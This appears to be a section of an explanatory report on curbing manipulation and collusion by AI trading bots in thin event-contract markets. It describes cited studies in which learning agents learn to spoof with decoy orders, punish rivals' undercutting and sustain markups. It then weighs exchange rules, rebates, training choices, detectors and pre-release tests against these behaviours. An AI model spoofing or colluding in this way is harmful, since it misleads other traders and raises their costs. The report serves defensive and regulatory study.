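However, a finer tick lets anyone get ahead of a large resting order by improving the price by a trivial amount, so traders have less reason to post such orders. When the currency-trading platform EBS introduced a finer tick, spreads narrowed but depth fell significantly, and fast traders took most of the benefit. On a thin contract, the few resting shares might be scattered over many prices. A spoofer would then need fewer shares to outweigh the quantity at the best price, although the narrower spread would reduce its potential gain.

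Language-model bots may also ignore the extra prices. Many of Tran and Yu's trained agents charged exactly 2.00, twice their cost, although they could have chosen a price in between.

### Making decoys expensive

An exchange could require every order to stay on the book for a minimum time. In the earlier example, a 1,000-share decoy stood for ten seconds and was worth 60 cents to the spoofer. It was unprofitable if damaging news came more often than about once every 25 minutes. With a one-minute minimum, news about once every two and a half hours would be enough to make it unprofitable.

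The rule would do little for a contract with a 5% chance each day of being settled by news. Even if a filled decoy left the trader with 1,000 worthless shares, the order would have to stay open for about 45 minutes before the expected loss exceeded the 60 cents.

Honest market makers would face the same risk. Suppose one has an order for 100 shares that it can't yet cancel when news changes each share's value by 9 cents, and it loses $9. If it trades 1,000 shares between such losses, it can recover the money by charging 0.9 cents more per share. On a thin contract where it trades only 100, it has to charge 9 cents more per share.

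A cancellation fee has a similar problem. A fee of 0.06 cents a share would wipe out the spoofer's 60-cent gain on 1,000 decoy shares. But if 200 shares are enough to tilt a thinner order book, the fee would have to be 0.3 cents. A market maker that cancels 20 shares for each one it trades would then pay 6 cents per share traded, more than the whole spread on most of the Polymarket contracts in Dubach's sample.

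An exchange could charge per message instead, but a bot would pay the same to cancel an order for 1,000 shares as an order for one. Byrd's learner paid a small fee for every message and still learned to spoof.

### Periodic auctions

In a periodic auction, an exchange collects orders for a set interval and executes them together at one price. The design Aldridge describes uses sealed bids, so there is no visible order book for a decoy to distort. If the exchange published a provisional price before each auction, a spoofer could still place a bid to move that price and then withdraw the bid. The CFTC's guidance already applies the spoofing ban to orders placed before a market opens.

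Sealed bids also prevent rivals from matching a lower price before the customer trades, so a bot that undercuts keeps the whole gain from that auction.

Auctions could make retaliation easier in another way, because if the exchange publishes the results, each bot can see after every round whether someone undercut it. The pricing game in which Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners colluded was similar: the bots chose prices simultaneously, then saw what the others had chosen. An exchange that wanted to discourage collusion might therefore publish the price and total volume but not the individual offers.

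The main drawback of frequent auctions is delay, which seems to hurt thinly traded assets most. According to a study that Aldridge cites, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price accuracy improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy improved only marginally for large ones. But individual investors in smaller stocks lost more after the switch, and faster traders captured more of the gains.

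Aldridge also discusses a theoretical result that auctions should be about as frequent as news when it arrives on a schedule, but much more frequent when it arrives at random, so that traders can respond. An auction just after each inflation report could therefore suit a contract on inflation, but a daily auction would be too infrequent for a contract on a minister's resignation.

Very thin contracts may be an exception. Pooling orders can keep a market going when fear of better-informed traders would otherwise stop people from trading. Traders in the quietest event contracts already wait hours between trades, so they might lose little by waiting for an auction, provided enough of them took part.

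### Paying for narrow quotes

Exchanges already reward narrow quotes, and Han tested whether such payments can break up learned cooperation. In the simulation, Q-learning market makers quote prices for a stock, and investors send more orders when spreads are narrow. The exchange pays market makers a rebate on each share they trade and funds it by charging investors. Han measured whether spreads were above the competitive level, but not whether market makers retaliated against a rival that undercut them.

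A higher rebate did not always make trading cheaper. Suppose, for example, that a single market maker can sell either 100 shares at a margin of 2 cents or 180 shares at a margin of 1 cent, and that the buyers' fee equals the rebate.

| Rebate per share | Profit at 2-cent margin | Profit at 1-cent margin | Buyer's cost per share, including the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.80 | 2.0 cents |
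| 0.2 cents | $2.20 | $2.16 | 2.2 cents |
| 0.3 cents | $2.30 | $2.34 | 1.3 cents |
| 1.5 cents | $3.50 | $4.50 | 2.5 cents |

A rebate of 0.2 cents is too small to change the market maker's quote, so buyers pay the old margin plus a fee. A slightly larger rebate is enough to change the quote. Once the market maker quotes the lowest available margin, increasing the rebate further only raises the fee.

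Han found that more volatile prices helped the market makers keep spreads wide. The rebate then had to be so large that the fee could use up most of the saving. In markets that already had enough market makers, rebates raised investors' costs instead of increasing competition. Reversing the arrangement, so that market makers pay the fee and investors receive the rebate, lowered costs for price-sensitive investors and significantly increased trading volume.

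Event exchanges can avoid part of this problem by paying only for narrow quotes. In the example, a rebate restricted to the 1-cent margin would need to exceed only 0.11 cents, compared with 0.25 cents if the exchange paid it on every trade. If the exchange also funded the rebate itself, buyers would not pay a fee.

The money can attract other abuses, though. O'Boyle (2026), in *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*, reports that the CFTC warned exchanges in August about rewards that could encourage wash trading. A trader with two accounts could trade with itself to collect a reward for volume, and on a thin contract those trades might be most of the activity. Rewards for resting orders avoid that problem but can pay for decoy orders. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, see the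 warning as a sign of closer scrutiny of exchanges' filings.

### What developers can change in training

Developers choose the opponents a bot trains against. Tran and Yu trained several language models, and the only ones that punished undercutting were some of those that had faced a cheating partner. Leaving such partners out of training might therefore make a bot less likely to learn to punish undercutting. Self-play is not a safe substitute, because their seller still learned a markup from it, though only a fixed one. A bot that has never faced an aggressive rival may also lose money to one.

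The developer also decides how much weight the agent gives to future profit. When Tran and Yu's seller was rewarded only for current profit, it undercut its partner until prices were competitive. Giving future profit little weight should also make spoofing harder to learn. With a discount factor of zero, the Q-table entry for placing a misleading bid would include only the cost of sending the order, not any gain from the later sale.

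Honest market makers also wait for their profit, since they buy shares now and sell them later. A developer could make up for the short horizon by rewarding every rise in the value of the bot's holdings. But the bot would then earn an immediate reward whenever a decoy pushed up the price, which could bring the problem back.

Short horizons do not eliminate learning bias either. Asker and colleagues' short-sighted Q-learners charged lower prices once they calculated the profit from prices they had not charged. A quoting bot could similarly use public trade records to estimate what a narrower spread would have earned, though such estimates would be rough on a thinly traded contract.

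Another option is to withhold the actions that spoofing requires. Byrd's restricted learner could not spoof because it could not post or cancel resting orders, but that would also make it useless as a market maker. A less drastic option is to limit order size, since only large orders tilt the order book in García Arenas's model. But on a thin contract, a bid for 200 shares can be large enough to tilt the book, and a stricter limit would prevent the bot from supplying the depth that such contracts lack.

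Penalties during training, like those Byrd used, leave the bot more freedom but discourage only what the detector recognises.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes using such detectors at several levels. One would run alongside each bot and intervene within milliseconds. Another would combine orders from all of a firm's bots, because one bot might place misleading bids while another sells. Regulators would run detectors across firms, and outside auditors would check the system. The paper applies this design to spoofing as a case study but does not build or test it.

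### Testing a bot before release

Bots can behave very differently after the same training, so testing the finished bot matters as much as choosing the training method. Developers can force a price cut in a copy of the market, as in Tran and Yu's audit, to check whether a bot punishes undercutting. To test for spoofing, they could run two copies of the market with the same random draws and remove the bot's cancelled bids from one. If other traders pay less in that copy and most of the bot's profit disappears, the bids were probably misleading them.

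The simulated traders must react to the bot, so simply replaying recorded orders won't work. They should also resemble the traders the bot will meet, because the same learner could have looked harmless in a simulation with more cautious traders than Byrd's.

Testers need many sessions to detect rare behaviour. If a bot spoofs in one session out of 100, a test of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 sessions to reduce that chance to 5%.

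Firms usually can't get copies of their rivals' bots to test against. A vendor that sells one bot to many customers can at least test it against copies of itself. The vendor could also include different models in the test, although the evidence that variety weakens coordination is limited.
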